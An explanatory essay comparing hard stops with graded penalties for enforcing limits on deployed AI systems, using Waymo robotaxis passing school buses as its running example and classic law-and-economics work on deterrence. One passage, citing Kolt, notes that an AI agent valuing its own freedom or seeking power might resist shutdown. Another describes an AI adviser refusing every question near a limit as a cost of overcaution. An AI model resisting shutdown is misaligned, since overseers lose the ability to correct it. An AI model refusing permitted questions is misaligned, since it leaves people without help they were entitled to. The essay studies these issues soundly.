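# Hard stops and graded penalties for enforcing limits on deployed AI systems

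## The two designs and a running example

A company that deploys an AI system accepts limits on what the system may do. A driverless taxi must not pass a school bus that has stopped for children, and a program that buys supplies for a firm must not exceed its budget. If the system violates a limit, a hard stop switches it off for a set period such as a week, until the company fixes the fault, or permanently. A graded penalty instead charges for each violation, more for serious ones, and leaves the system running. Regulators use both on companies, and engineers build similar mechanisms into the software. Which works better depends mostly on a few quantities, such as what the company earns, how many violations people notice and how long it takes to notice them.

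### The terms, on one case

The running example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. All fifty US states forbid drivers to pass a school bus that has its stop sign out, according to SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?* That prohibition is a *limit*, meaning a stated bound on what a deployed AI system may do, together with a test for whether the system has crossed it. The test here is whether the car passed the bus while the stop sign was out, which is easier to determine than whether a system misled a customer. Each crossing is a *violation*, whether or not anyone notices it. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports 24 violations by Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, between the start of the school year in August 2025 and January 2026.

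The *operator* is the company that runs the AI system and earns from it. In Austin that is Waymo; for ChatGPT it is OpenAI; for a bank that scores loan applicants with a model it bought, it is the bank. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes supply chains in which one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a third uses it, and none of them has complete information. A penalty on a bank in such a chain may punish a fault that the bank could neither foresee nor repair.

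The *enforcer* is whoever or whatever applies the consequence. In Austin, the school-district police are the enforcer when they mail a citation to a car's registered owner. A regulator or a court can be the enforcer, and so can the operator. For example, Reed and colleagues read article 26 of the EU's AI Act as putting an absolute duty on companies that use a high-risk system to suspend it when their monitoring shows a problem. A program can also be the enforcer, such as a check that refuses any payment above a set amount.

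A violation has consequences only if someone notices it. Every Austin school bus carries several cameras. A program flags suspected violations, staff at a contractor called Bus Patrol screen the clips, and the police decide which ones deserve a citation. The *detection probability* is the chance that someone notices a given violation and attributes it to the system. That chance is high near a bus with cameras and presumably close to zero for an illegal turn on an empty street. The *detection lag* is the time between a violation and its detection, which in Austin is the time until a police officer rules on the clip. A *false alarm* is a report of a violation that did not happen. If the program flags a taxi that passed before the stop arm came out, the screeners are supposed to discard the clip.

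California instead relies on police officers to spot violations. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), since July 1, 2026, an officer who observes an apparent traffic violation may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. This nearly eliminates the lag, but the probability of detection now depends on where officers are.

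*Continuation value* is what the operator expects to earn from running the system in future, which it would lose in a permanent stop. Waymo ran more than 250,000 trips a week in 2025, according to SlashGear. Its continuation value is the profit it expects from all future trips, including those in cities it has yet to enter. That amount doesn't depend on the size of a fine. Waymo risked up to $139,356,994 in federal penalties in the school-bus investigation. A company that expects to earn far more than that would lose more from a permanent stop than from the largest possible fine.

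### Halting, charging and blocking

A *hard stop* is a design in which any violation halts the whole system for a fixed time, until the operator meets a condition, or permanently. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily prohibited ChatGPT because, as Reed and colleagues recount, the service was putting personal data into its outputs without a legitimate ground. The order stopped harmless conversations as well as unlawful outputs. It is a good example of a stop, but not quite of a hard stop, because a hard stop is a standing rule. The operator knows before the first violation that any violation will halt the system, and can plan for it.

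A *graded penalty* applies to each violation and depends on its seriousness, while the system keeps running. Austin's citations mostly fit this design, since the police issue one per violation and the taxis stay on the road. A fully graded scheme would also set higher fines for some passes than for others. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the school district on a taxi that drove past a bus while a student was still in the road, and few people would set the same fine for that as for a pass on an empty street. Data protection authorities impose larger fines. France and the United Kingdom, among other measures, fined Clearview AI, which had scraped more than three billion facial images.

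An *action block* prevents one forbidden action while the system continues with everything else. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet describes a California rule that keeps driverless cars out of an emergency area until the incident ends. Software that keeps a robotaxi fleet out of that area is an action block, and the taxis continue to serve the rest of the city. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes an action block for software agents. A gate checks each action before it takes effect, blocks any purchase that is over budget, and lets the agent move on to the next order.

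A block acts before the harm, whereas a stop or a penalty acts after it. A fully reliable block would leave nothing to punish, so there would be no reason to compare the two designs. But a block needs a test that the software can run in time and get right. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, the gate let no hard violations through when its tests were exact, but when the tests had errors, more violations got through as the error rate rose. Many limits have no such test. It may take months to find out that an AI adviser misled a client, and by then somebody has to choose between stopping the system and imposing a penalty.

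Real measures often fall between these types. Republic World reports that the Austin district asked Waymo to halt operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law, and that Waymo refused. The halt would have been wider than an action block, because it would have stopped lawful trips too, but narrower than a hard stop, because the fleet would have run for the rest of the day. It was also only a request. The district could cite the cars but evidently could not order them off the road.

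Charging for violations also raises the question of whether payment buys permission. *Prices and Sanctions?*, Living Economics' summary of a 1984 article by the legal economist Robert Cooter, explains that a person's costs jump at the edge of the forbidden zone under a sanction but not under a price. Some people treat a sanction as a price anyway and discount it by their chance of getting caught, and a company can be expected to do so routinely. A graded penalty equal to the harm is close to a price, since an operator that gains more than the harm will pay and carry on. That is a defect if the limit means "never", but it is how the scheme should work if the limit means "only when it is worth it".

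### The company and the system

Either design can apply to the company that runs the system or to the system itself. A company responds to fines and to limits on its market access, which regulators can control through permits. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles can go as far as suspending or revoking a driverless-car company's licence. The software does what its program permits or what its training rewarded, so it doesn't respond to fines or the loss of a permit.

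One of the Austin violations, on January 12, 2026, illustrates the gap. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Fines of any size played no part in that exchange. A larger fine might have led Waymo to train its assistants better, or to write a rule that keeps the car stopped whatever the assistant replies, but the company would first have had to decide on either change, which would have reached the road some time later.

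Austin police say that about 98% of those who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, according to Fox 7 Austin, while Waymo received two dozen. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of stopped buses a week across the country, while a private driver meets one now and then, so a fleet will receive repeat citations at an error rate that would leave most individual drivers with none. But the comparison does reflect a real difference, because a private driver who receives a citation also decides what to do at the next bus, whereas in a fleet the company receives the citation and software makes that decision.

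The repair was also slow. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and announced a recall in December, but violations continued into January. The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the fix had failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, a period that includes the summer holidays.

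Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, makes the argument more generally. The law restrains human agents by ending the relationship, by imposing penalties and by informal sanctions such as disgrace, but penalties and disgrace only work on someone who minds them. Kolt quotes the lawyers Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and that a penalty deters a robot only if somebody has encoded its cost in the algorithm. However, an agent that values its own funds acquires a conflict of interest with the people it works for, and an agent that values its own freedom has a reason to resist a shutdown. Kolt adds that the trouble with AI agents is often incompetence, which incentives can't fix. This is the default case, but Kolt also cites research on power-seeking tendencies in AI systems. A system with such tendencies might well react to the prospect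 of a stop, though hardly in the way an enforcer would want.

### Where the comparison comes from

The economics of law enforcement goes back to *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968), which treated the chance of catching an offender and the size and form of the punishment as things for a government to choose together. To compare forms of punishment, Becker converted each into its monetary equivalent for the offender. For a prison term, this is the earnings forgone plus the value the prisoner puts on lost freedom and consumption. A hard stop can be compared with a penalty in the same way, by counting the earnings forgone while the system stands idle. Becker's contrast between fines and prison also applies to stops. A fine transfers money, so society loses little beyond the cost of collection. Prison also burdens people other than the offender, as a stop burdens customers who lose a service,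 but prison and stops both prevent offences while they last.

Engineers know the same choice from constrained optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best course of action within bounds. Write *R* for the reward a system collects and *V* for the number of its violations. The designer can maximise *R* subject to *V* = 0, or maximise *R* − *M* × *V*, where *M* is the penalty per violation. Besanson calls the first a hard constraint and the second a soft constraint, and constructs a two-action example in which no finite *M* can guarantee *V* = 0, because a higher-reward action remains worthwhile if its chance of violation is small enough. The two designs can also be combined. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses a training method in which each violation can trigger a stop that removes all later reward,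 with a probability proportional to the violation's severity.

### The running example

Suppose an operator runs an AI service that earns $200,000 a week after running costs. Each violation saves the operator $10,000, perhaps because the system skips a check that takes staff time, and costs other people $30,000, for a net loss to society of $20,000. The operator still comes out ahead unless the violation has consequences. A hard stop lasts one week unless otherwise stated. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

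The violation in the example may be accidental. The $10,000 may also be what the operator would have to spend on better testing or more people to supervise the system in order to prevent the violation.

The starting conditions are more favorable than those of any real regime. The enforcer sees every violation the moment it happens, never reports one that did not happen, and lets the system restart after exactly a week. The operator cares only about money. Later sections change one condition at a time, holding the others fixed, so any change in the result comes from that condition.

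A designer has five questions to answer, and should take them in this order, because each of the later answers can upset a figure that looked sound before:

1. What does a violation cost the operator? Under a graded penalty this is the charge; under a hard stop it is the earnings forgone while the system stands idle.
2. How many violations does anyone see? An operator will weigh any cost by the chance of having to bear it.
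3. How late does detection come? A system can commit a good many further violations before the enforcer learns of the first.
4. How often is the alarm wrong? A false alarm charges or halts an operator that kept to the limit.
5. What ends a stop? It may be a date, or a repair that somebody has verified, and some stops never end.

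## Work out what each design makes a violation cost

Suppose that the enforcer sees every violation the moment it happens. An operator that cares only about money then commits a violation if it gains more than the enforcer's response takes away, and otherwise complies. Becker derived this condition from the economist's usual account of choice. Let *Y* be the offender's income from the offence, *f* the monetary equivalent of the punishment, *p* the probability of conviction, and *U* the value the offender puts on an amount of money. The expected utility of the offence is

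*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

and a person offends if this exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. When detection is certain, *p* equals 1 and the second term drops out, which leaves *U*(*Y* − *f*). The offence is then worth committing only if *Y* is greater than *f*.

In the running example a violation saves the operator $10,000, so any fine above $10,000 deters it. A fine of $30,000 also makes the operator bear the whole harm. This operator would comply under either an $11,000 or a $30,000 fine, but the enforcer seldom knows what a violation is worth. If skipping the check saves $20,000 on a busy day, an operator facing an $11,000 fine skips it, and society loses $10,000 on balance. A $30,000 fine prevents that violation. It doesn't prevent one that saves $50,000, and by Becker's reasoning it shouldn't, because the saving exceeds the harm. Becker adds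 the cost of catching the offender to the fine, so if each violation cost the enforcer $5,000 to investigate, the right fine would be $35,000.

A one-week stop costs the operator $200,000, which is twenty times what it gains.

The same condition applies to the training of AI systems. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one model to solve programming problems while a second model audits the answers. The solver's "deterrence margin" is the probability of an audit times the gap between the reward for good behaviour and the reward for bad, minus whatever the solver gains from a persuasive wrong answer. If the auditor checks every answer, the gap only has to exceed that gain. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, so the model need not weigh rewards itself.

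### Size and form

A week's stop seems much tougher than a fine in large part because it costs the operator more. A $200,000 fine would cost this operator as much as the week's stop and deter a first violation just as well, while a stop of about 25 hours would cost it $30,000. Anyone comparing the two designs should therefore make the amounts equal before looking at the remaining differences.

The table below does this for three responses. It includes a second, more serious violation, which saves the operator $40,000 and costs other people $500,000. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

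| | Graded penalty equal to the harm | Flat fine of $200,000 | One-week stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a minor violation | $30,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of a grave violation | $500,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of a minor violation eight hours before the operator closes for good | $30,000 | $200,000 | about $9,500 |
| Who receives the money | the public purse | the public purse | nobody |
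| Further violations in the next week | possible | possible | impossible |

Stopping a system prevents further violations until it restarts, but an operator that is only fined can violate the limit again an hour later if it is willing to pay another fine.

Whether that prevention justifies the stop depends on how many violations the system would have committed in the idle week. If customers value the service at $100,000 a week more than they pay for it and have no alternative, the stop destroys $300,000 of value, including the operator's lost earnings. If each violation is an accident that earns the operator nothing and does $30,000 of harm to others, the stop has to prevent ten of them to break even. Prevention alone is therefore a weak reason to stop a system that violates a limit once a month, but a strong reason to stop one that has begun to violate it every hour.

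Becker multiplies a punishment's cost to the offender by a coefficient, *b*, to get its cost to society. The coefficient is about zero for a fine and above one for prison. For the stop just described, it is 1.5, because society loses $300,000 when the operator loses $200,000. It would be lower if customers could switch to a rival for the week.

Society bears this loss only when a stop takes place, though. A threat that keeps the operator within the limit leaves nobody without a service. If every violation were deliberate and every operator had enough to lose, hard stops would cause almost no such loss. The loss comes from accidents, which no threat can eliminate entirely, and from operators that the threat doesn't deter.

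### Operators with little left to lose

A $30,000 fine costs every operator $30,000, if it has the money, but the cost of a week's stop depends on what the operator would have earned that week. Becker observed that a prison sentence of a given length costs more to people who earn more, so sentences would have to be shorter for people with higher incomes to cost everyone the same. Likewise, a week's stop costs the operator in the example $200,000 and would cost one ten times as large $2 million. A small operator that earns $8,000 a week would lose less from the stop than the $10,000 it saves by violating the limit, so it will violate the limit even though it is certain to be halted each time.

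A week-long stop can cost the operator more or less than a week's earnings. The operator loses less if customers postpone their orders until the restart, and more if they leave for a competitor and stay there. A stop might even save money if the service runs at a loss, but a company usually keeps such a service going because it expects profits later, and a stop could endanger those.

An operator about to leave the market has the least to lose from a stop. Suppose the operator in the example plans to close its service for good on Friday at midnight. With five days left, a stop costs it about $143,000. With eight hours left, a stop costs it only about $9,500, and the violation becomes profitable. Making the stop permanent wouldn't help, because the service would run for only eight more hours anyway. A $30,000 fine works just as well in the last hour, since the enforcer can collect it from the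 operator's earlier earnings.

The gap can be longer than eight hours because earnings tend to decline well before a service closes. Once they fall below $10,000 a week, a one-week stop no longer deters the violation. A similar problem may arise when a company is about to replace a system. If the enforcer can halt only the old system, the company loses little by letting it run carelessly in its final weeks.

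At the other extreme, an operator that expects to run the service for three more years would lose $31.2 million from a permanent stop, before discounting future losses. The harm from the violation is $30,000 in either case. Permanent stops therefore penalize operators by very different amounts, for reasons unrelated to what they did wrong.

### Minor and grave violations

*Marginal deterrence* is the extra expected penalty for a further or worse violation, given those already committed. The economist George Stigler made it central to the design of penalties. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, reprinting a 1970 article) gives the example of a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars and so "had just as well take $5,000". By the same reasoning, a state that executes people for minor assault as well as for murder has no heavier punishment left to deter murder.

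A flat stop has this defect, but it matters only when an operator is going to violate the limit anyway. An operator with years of business ahead of it will commit neither violation in the example, because it would lose $200,000, more than it could gain from either. An operator eight hours from closing would come out about $500 ahead from the minor violation and about $30,500 ahead from the grave one, so it will choose the grave one. If penalties equaled the harm, it would lose money on either.

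Even an operator with a long future can find itself in this position. Suppose a fault has made a violation unavoidable, and the operator can only choose between a minor one and a grave one. The grave violation saves it $30,000 more than the minor one. Under a flat stop, the grave violation costs no more than the minor one, but under a graded penalty it costs $470,000 more. For example, a driverless taxi might notice a school bus's stop arm too late to stop before reaching it. The taxi could still pass at walking pace instead of full speed, but a flat stop gives its operator no financial reason to program it to slow down.

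To avoid this, Stigler says the expected penalty must rise with the expected gain, so that a larger offence never leaves the offender better off than a smaller one. He points out that in Becker's formula, the offender's expected utility grows with *Y* if *p* and *f* stay fixed, so a single punishment for everything encourages the larger crime. He also argues that harm tends to grow faster than the amount involved: a thief who takes twice as much does more than twice the damage. If that holds for AI systems, a penalty strictly proportional to the sum involved or the number of people affected will be too low for the worst violations.

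This defect comes from applying the same penalty to every violation, so a flat fine of $200,000 has it too. An enforcer could restore some marginal deterrence by making stops longer for graver violations, as courts do with prison terms. But an enforcer who permanently stops a system for minor breaches has no harsher penalty left for grave ones.

### What an operator will spend to avoid an accident

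The size of a stop affects how much an operator spends to prevent accidental violations, as well as whether it commits deliberate ones. If a stop would cost the operator $200,000, it will spend up to that much to prevent an accident that would cost other people only $30,000. Suppose an extra round of testing costs $120,000 and would prevent exactly one accidental violation. An operator facing the stop will pay for the testing, which leaves society $90,000 worse off than if the accident had happened. An operator facing a $30,000 fine will skip the testing and pay the fine. Most precautions only make an accident less likely, but the proportions stay the same. A measure that cuts the chance of an accident by ten percentage points is worth $3,000 to society and $20,000 to an operator facing the stop.

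The operator can also avoid accidents by doing less. Suppose one feature of the service will earn $50,000 over its lifetime and cause one accidental violation. The feature is worth keeping because it earns more than the harm it does, and its customers presumably benefit too, but an operator under threat of a stop will remove it. In an AI adviser, the same caution might mean refusing every question near the limit, and the people who would have received a harmless and useful answer have no way to complain to the enforcer.

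Attitudes to risk probably make this worse. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, the optimal fine can be expected to be lower for people who dislike risk, because a lower fine exposes them to less risk and because they are easier to deter. Operators face the risk of accidents even when detection is certain. A small firm that couldn't survive an idle week will take more care than its expected loss would justify.

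A flat $200,000 fine would produce the same excess caution, so this too is an effect of the penalty's size, not its form. The caution is also excessive only if the harm really is $30,000. If the enforcer has underestimated the harm and an accident costs other people $300,000, the stop leads the operator to take too little care, and the $30,000 fine leads to far too little. Where nobody can rule out a very large harm, the enforcer may want some apparent over-caution.

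### Whether to price conduct or forbid it

So far the aim has been to make the operator pay for the harm. That makes sense if a violation is sometimes worth committing, but under many limits it never is. Cooter captures this difference by distinguishing a price, which is a charge for something the law permits, from a sanction, which is a punishment for something it forbids. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts Rent Seeking and the Limits of the Legal System*, explains that Cooter's prices make the wrongdoer internalise the harm, and gives pollution and speeding as examples of conduct that can be good or bad for society. Speeding is good for society when the time saved outweighs the harm from accidents.

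According to Living Economics, pricing has the greatest advantage when the costs of compliance and the benefits of non-compliance vary widely between people. Suppose two operators face the same limit, and each violation does $30,000 of harm to others. One can comply for $5,000, but the other would have to spend $50,000. If the enforcer charges $30,000 per violation, the first complies and the second pays the charge, which gives the lowest total cost. If the enforcer bans violations and enforces the ban with a hard stop, both comply, and the second spends $50,000 to prevent $30,000 of harm. If both could comply for $5,000, the ban and the price would have the same result.

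To set a price, the enforcer has to know the harm but not what operators gain, since they will compare the gain with the price themselves. To set a sanction, it has to know where the line belongs, and it needs only a rough upper bound on the gains. An enforcer that puts the harm at $15,000 when it is really $30,000 will let through every violation that gains the operator between those two sums. Halving a $200,000 sanction, by contrast, changes nothing for an operator that never gains more than $40,000. But if the enforcer draws the line in the wrong place, a heavy sanction will be very effective at suppressing conduct that was worth allowing. The summary of Cooter by Living Economics likewise concludes that the level of the penalty may matter less than the choice of the right standard, because most people obey a reasonable rule with a reasonable sanction behind it.

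By this test, the school bus rule should carry a sanction, because the line is clear, the possible harm is a child's death, and hardly anyone thinks a taxi company should be able to buy the right to pass. A spending limit on a purchasing program comes closer to justifying a price, because the harm is financial and an overrun is occasionally a good idea.

Becker wanted to use pricing much more widely. American courts often ordered companies that restrained trade to stop, and Becker proposed replacing these orders, and the break-up of companies, with fines equal to the harm. If a restraint is as harmful as economists usually think, the fine will exceed the company's gain and the company will give it up. If critics of that view are right and some restraints do more good than harm, the company will carry on and compensate society. The enforcer doesn't have to decide in advance who is right, which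 is attractive for new limits on AI systems, where the value of a limit may be disputed for years. Becker conceded that harm is hard to measure and that serious mistakes would be inevitable, though he expected rules of thumb to develop, as they have in civil suits. He also accepted that fines aren't enough on their own when the harm exceeds what the offender owns.

Economists disagree about whether the operator's gain should count at all. Becker subtracts the offender's gain from the harm to get the net damage to society. Stigler doubts that society places any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. Becker's view seems better for an operator that saves $10,000 in staff time, because those hours are free for other work. It is much weaker for an operator that makes $10,000 by misleading its customers, because they have lost what it gained.

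Setting a stop well takes more knowledge than setting a fine well. Becker notes that using imprisonment wisely requires knowing everything needed to use fines wisely, and also how strongly offences respond to punishment, because each prison term uses up resources. FindLaw adds that there is no simple formula for the optimal prison term. To set the best length for a stop, an enforcer has to weigh the weeks the system sits idle against the violations the stop deters and prevents. For a new kind of AI system, the enforcer will often have no data on either.

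A stop can give the impression that violations are for sale, just as a fine can. On Becker's view, six months in jail is the price of stealing a car, and it differs from a fine only in the unit of measurement. An operator that can gain $250,000 from a single violation will accept the idle week and come out $50,000 ahead. But a stop does limit how often the operator can violate the limit, because it has to wait for the restart before doing so again, whereas a fined operator can go on violating all week.

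### When a fine increases the conduct it punishes

All of this assumes that a penalty either deters violations or, if it is too small, has no effect. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a case in which a small fine increased the violations it was meant to deter. The researchers studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine in six randomly selected centers and used the other four as a control group. The fine was 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, and the centers added it to the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. At the start of the seventeenth week the researchers cancelled the fine, and they counted late arrivals for another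 four weeks.

Averaged over the six centers, late arrivals roughly doubled, from 8.0 a week before the fine to 16.4 while it was in force, and stood at 18.7 after it ended. In the control group, the average fell from 10.0 to 9.2 and then 8.3. The setting fits the assumption of perfect detection unusually well, because staff are certain to notice when a parent collects a child late.

Part of the result can be explained without psychology. A babysitter in Israel then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so many parents probably valued the extra time at more than the 10-shekel fine, and a fine below the gain doesn't deter. But Becker's condition can't explain why lateness increased. Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations and conclude that they can't tell from their data which of the two main ones is right.

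One of these explanations is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents had to guess what would happen if they overdid it, and the center might have excluded their child. Once the center introduced a fine, they inferred that it was lenient and would do nothing worse. This also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, because parents still remembered what they had learned.

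The other main explanation is about social norms. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. Afterwards they saw a service with a price and bought as much as they wanted. To explain the last four weeks as well, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that three norms for three facts is not ideal. They also mention a simpler possibility. A parent who comes late causes almost no extra trouble if others are already late, so the fine may just have changed the habit at the centers from punctuality to lateness.

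Later evidence is mixed. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) again saw lateness rise when six of ten centers introduced the fine, and rise further after they dropped it. The increase was greatest among families that had often been late before. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people to take on a task but let them break the agreement and leave a partner with more work. Average performance was the same with no fine, a low fine and a proportional fine, but subjects who cared about others performed worse when there was a fine, and more selfish subjects performed better. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the subjects who cared about others complied more, apparently because they could no longer regard it as a payment for the extra work. This result raises a difficulty for Becker's idea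 that fines should compensate the victims.

Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, had subjects take money from another person and charged them either a fee beforehand or a fine of the same amount afterwards. The fee reduced the amount they took, while the fine had no significant effect overall. If the idea of a price loosened people's restraint, we would expect them to have taken more under the fee than under the fine.

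None of these experiments involved a company, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over to companies. The explanation from social norms depends on guilt towards a teacher. Individual engineers and managers may feel something similar towards the people their system harms, and a fixed tariff might weaken it, but a company that already treats fines as a cost of business has little such guilt to lose. The explanation from information applies to companies at least as well as to parents, and perhaps better, because companies employ people to predict what regulators will do. An operator that feared losing its licence but receives only a $5,000 fine learns that the enforcer is more lenient than it expected, and may well take less care afterwards.

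Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They mention American day-care centers that announce large fees in proportion to the delay and seem to have few late parents. In the running example, a fine of $30,000, three times the gain, would not encourage violations, but a fine of $2,000 might, particularly if the operator had expected worse. In both day-care studies, the parents did not go back to their earlier behaviour when the fine ended, so an enforcer that tries a token fine may not be able to undo its effect by withdrawing it.

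## Adjust for violations that nobody detects

Suppose the enforcer in the running example detects only one violation in five, though it still detects those immediately. The $30,000 fine, which matched the harm when detection was certain, now costs the operator an average of $6,000 per violation. Skipping the check saves $10,000, so the operator skips it.

To deter the violation, the fine has to exceed $50,000, the gain divided by the detection probability. To make the operator bear the whole harm on average, it has to be $150,000, the harm divided by the detection probability. Because the enforcer misses four violations out of five, each amount is five times what it would be if every violation were detected. Economists call that factor the multiplier.

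The one-week stop is a better deterrent when detection is unlikely. It costs the operator $40,000 on average and deters the violation until the detection probability falls to 0.05. A flat fine of $200,000 would deter it equally well. Low detection also removes most of the excess caution that the stop causes, because the operator will now spend at most $40,000 to prevent an accident that does $30,000 of harm.

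The stop does worse against the grave violation, which saves the operator $40,000 and does $500,000 of harm to others. At a detection probability of 0.2, the expected cost of the stop equals the gain, so any drop in detection makes the grave violation profitable. The table gives the detection probability that each response must exceed to deter a violation.

| | Minor violation (gain $10,000) | Grave violation (gain $40,000) |
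|---|---|---|
| Fine equal to the harm | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Fine of five times the harm | 0.07 | 0.016 |
| One-week stop | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Permanent stop (three years' earnings) | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |

An enforcer should estimate the detection probability and set the multiplier separately for each kind of violation, because people usually notice grave harm more easily than lesser harm.

The arithmetic suggests that an enforcer can uphold any limit cheaply by inspecting rarely and punishing very heavily. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) restates this argument and traces it to Becker. If the fine is below the most an offender can pay, the enforcer can save money on inspectors by raising the fine and inspecting less often, while keeping the expected fine the same. By this argument, the best fine is the most an offender can pay.

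Evidence on how people respond to punishment counts against this. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) cite the criminologist Daniel Nagin's work for the claim that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. They infer that governments may get more from investing in AI monitoring than from raising penalties, and that well-publicised cases may matter mainly because they make punishment seem more certain. Nagin studies crime, and a company whose lawyers calculate its exposure may behave more as the formula predicts than a burglar does. But the company's engineers decide which checks to run, and they probably think more about whether anyone will inspect their work than about the maximum fine.

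### Operators that cannot pay

A multiplied fine works only if the operator can pay it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, complain that economists have used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, although the first escapes detection and the second lacks money. The two problems make each other worse, because a low chance of detection calls for a larger fine, which is more likely to exceed what the operator owns.

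Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses how limited assets affect the care people take to avoid accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way. Let *x* be the cost of care, *q*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that care, and *L* the loss it causes. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x* + *q*(*x*) × *L*. An injurer who is indifferent to risk and has assets *y* worth less than *L* minimises *x* + *q*(*x*) × *y* instead, and so takes too little care, or none if *y* is very small.

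In the running example, the detection probability is 0.2. An operator that owns $45,000 can therefore lose at most $9,000 on average, so no fine can deter it from a violation that saves it $10,000. An operator with $150,000 will avoid the minor violation. But a $2.5 million fine for the grave one would cost it only $150,000, or $30,000 on average, and the grave violation saves it $40,000. Because operators can't pay more than they own, a graded penalty becomes flat at the top of the scale, and marginal deterrence disappears for the most harmful violations.

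A statutory maximum also limits the expected fine, even for a rich operator. If the law caps the fine at $40,000 per violation and one violation in five is detected, the expected fine is at most $8,000 per violation.

A stop takes future earnings instead of present assets, so it works better than a fine against a young company with little cash and good prospects. An enforcer can reach the same earnings by letting the company pay a fine in instalments, but once the debt exceeds everything the company owns and expects to earn, its owners do better to close it.

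The effect of a penalty also depends on the form of liability. Shavell compares strict liability, under which the injurer pays for every accident, with the negligence rule, under which it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose detection is certain, an operator owns $150,000, and $20,000 of testing would cut the chance of a $300,000 accident from 20% to 10%. Testing would reduce the expected harm by $30,000. Under strict liability, it would save the operator only $15,000 in expected payments, because the operator can't pay more than it owns, so the operator skips it. Under the negligence rule, the operator tests, because testing saves it the full $30,000 it would otherwise expect to pay. A penalty for omitting a precaution can therefore deter a company that has too little money to be deterred by a penalty for accidents, provided that the enforcer knows which precaution to require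 and can check that it was taken.

Shavell reviews several other remedies:

- *Compulsory insurance* makes the operator pay a premium equal to the expected harm. It also improves precautions if the insurer can observe them and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, the insured operator may take less care than an uninsured one, which at least risked its own assets.
- *A minimum level of assets* keeps out operators that could not pay. It also keeps out some that should stay. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage in the worst case but only $100,000 in expectation, and a $2 million requirement would exclude owners willing to pay the $100,000.
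- *Liability for a parent company or another party with control* gives someone with money a reason to supervise the operator.
- *Direct safety rules* don't depend on the operator's wealth, but they do depend on a regulator that can write good ones.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, returns to the first two remedies and again warns that they may keep out operators who have few assets but do worthwhile work. For AI systems, insurance looks most promising where the insurer can inspect logs and test results, and least promising where safety depends on how well a company supervises its staff, which an insurer seldom sees.

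### How to estimate the detection probability

An enforcer can't calculate the multiplier without knowing what share of violations it misses. If it thinks it detects 40% of them but actually detects 20%, it will set the fine at $75,000 instead of $150,000, and the operator's fines will cover only half the harm. Nobody can count undetected violations directly, but there are at least three ways to estimate them.

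A random audit is one way to estimate the detection probability. Suppose a system took 100,000 logged actions last year and the enforcer recorded 100 violations. Auditors examine 1,000 actions chosen at random and find five violations, which implies about 500 in total and a detection probability of 0.2. Because the auditors found only five, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 160 to 1,170 violations in total. The detection probability could therefore be between 0.09 and 0.62, and the right fine between about $49,000 and $350,000. An audit of 20,000 actions that found 100 violations would narrow the range for the detection probability to between 0.16 and 0.25. Both estimates are reliable only if the logs are complete and the auditors recognise the violations they examine.

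Seeded tests are cheaper. The enforcer adds known violations to the stream of cases and counts how many are detected. In Austin, the police could mix clips of real violations into the material that the contractor's staff screen. This would measure the screening but not the chance that a camera filmed the violation in the first place. Detection usually takes several steps, and the enforcer has to multiply their probabilities. If cameras film half of all violations, the software flags 80% of those and an officer upholds half of the flags, the detection probability is 0.2. Estimating each step separately also shows which one to improve.

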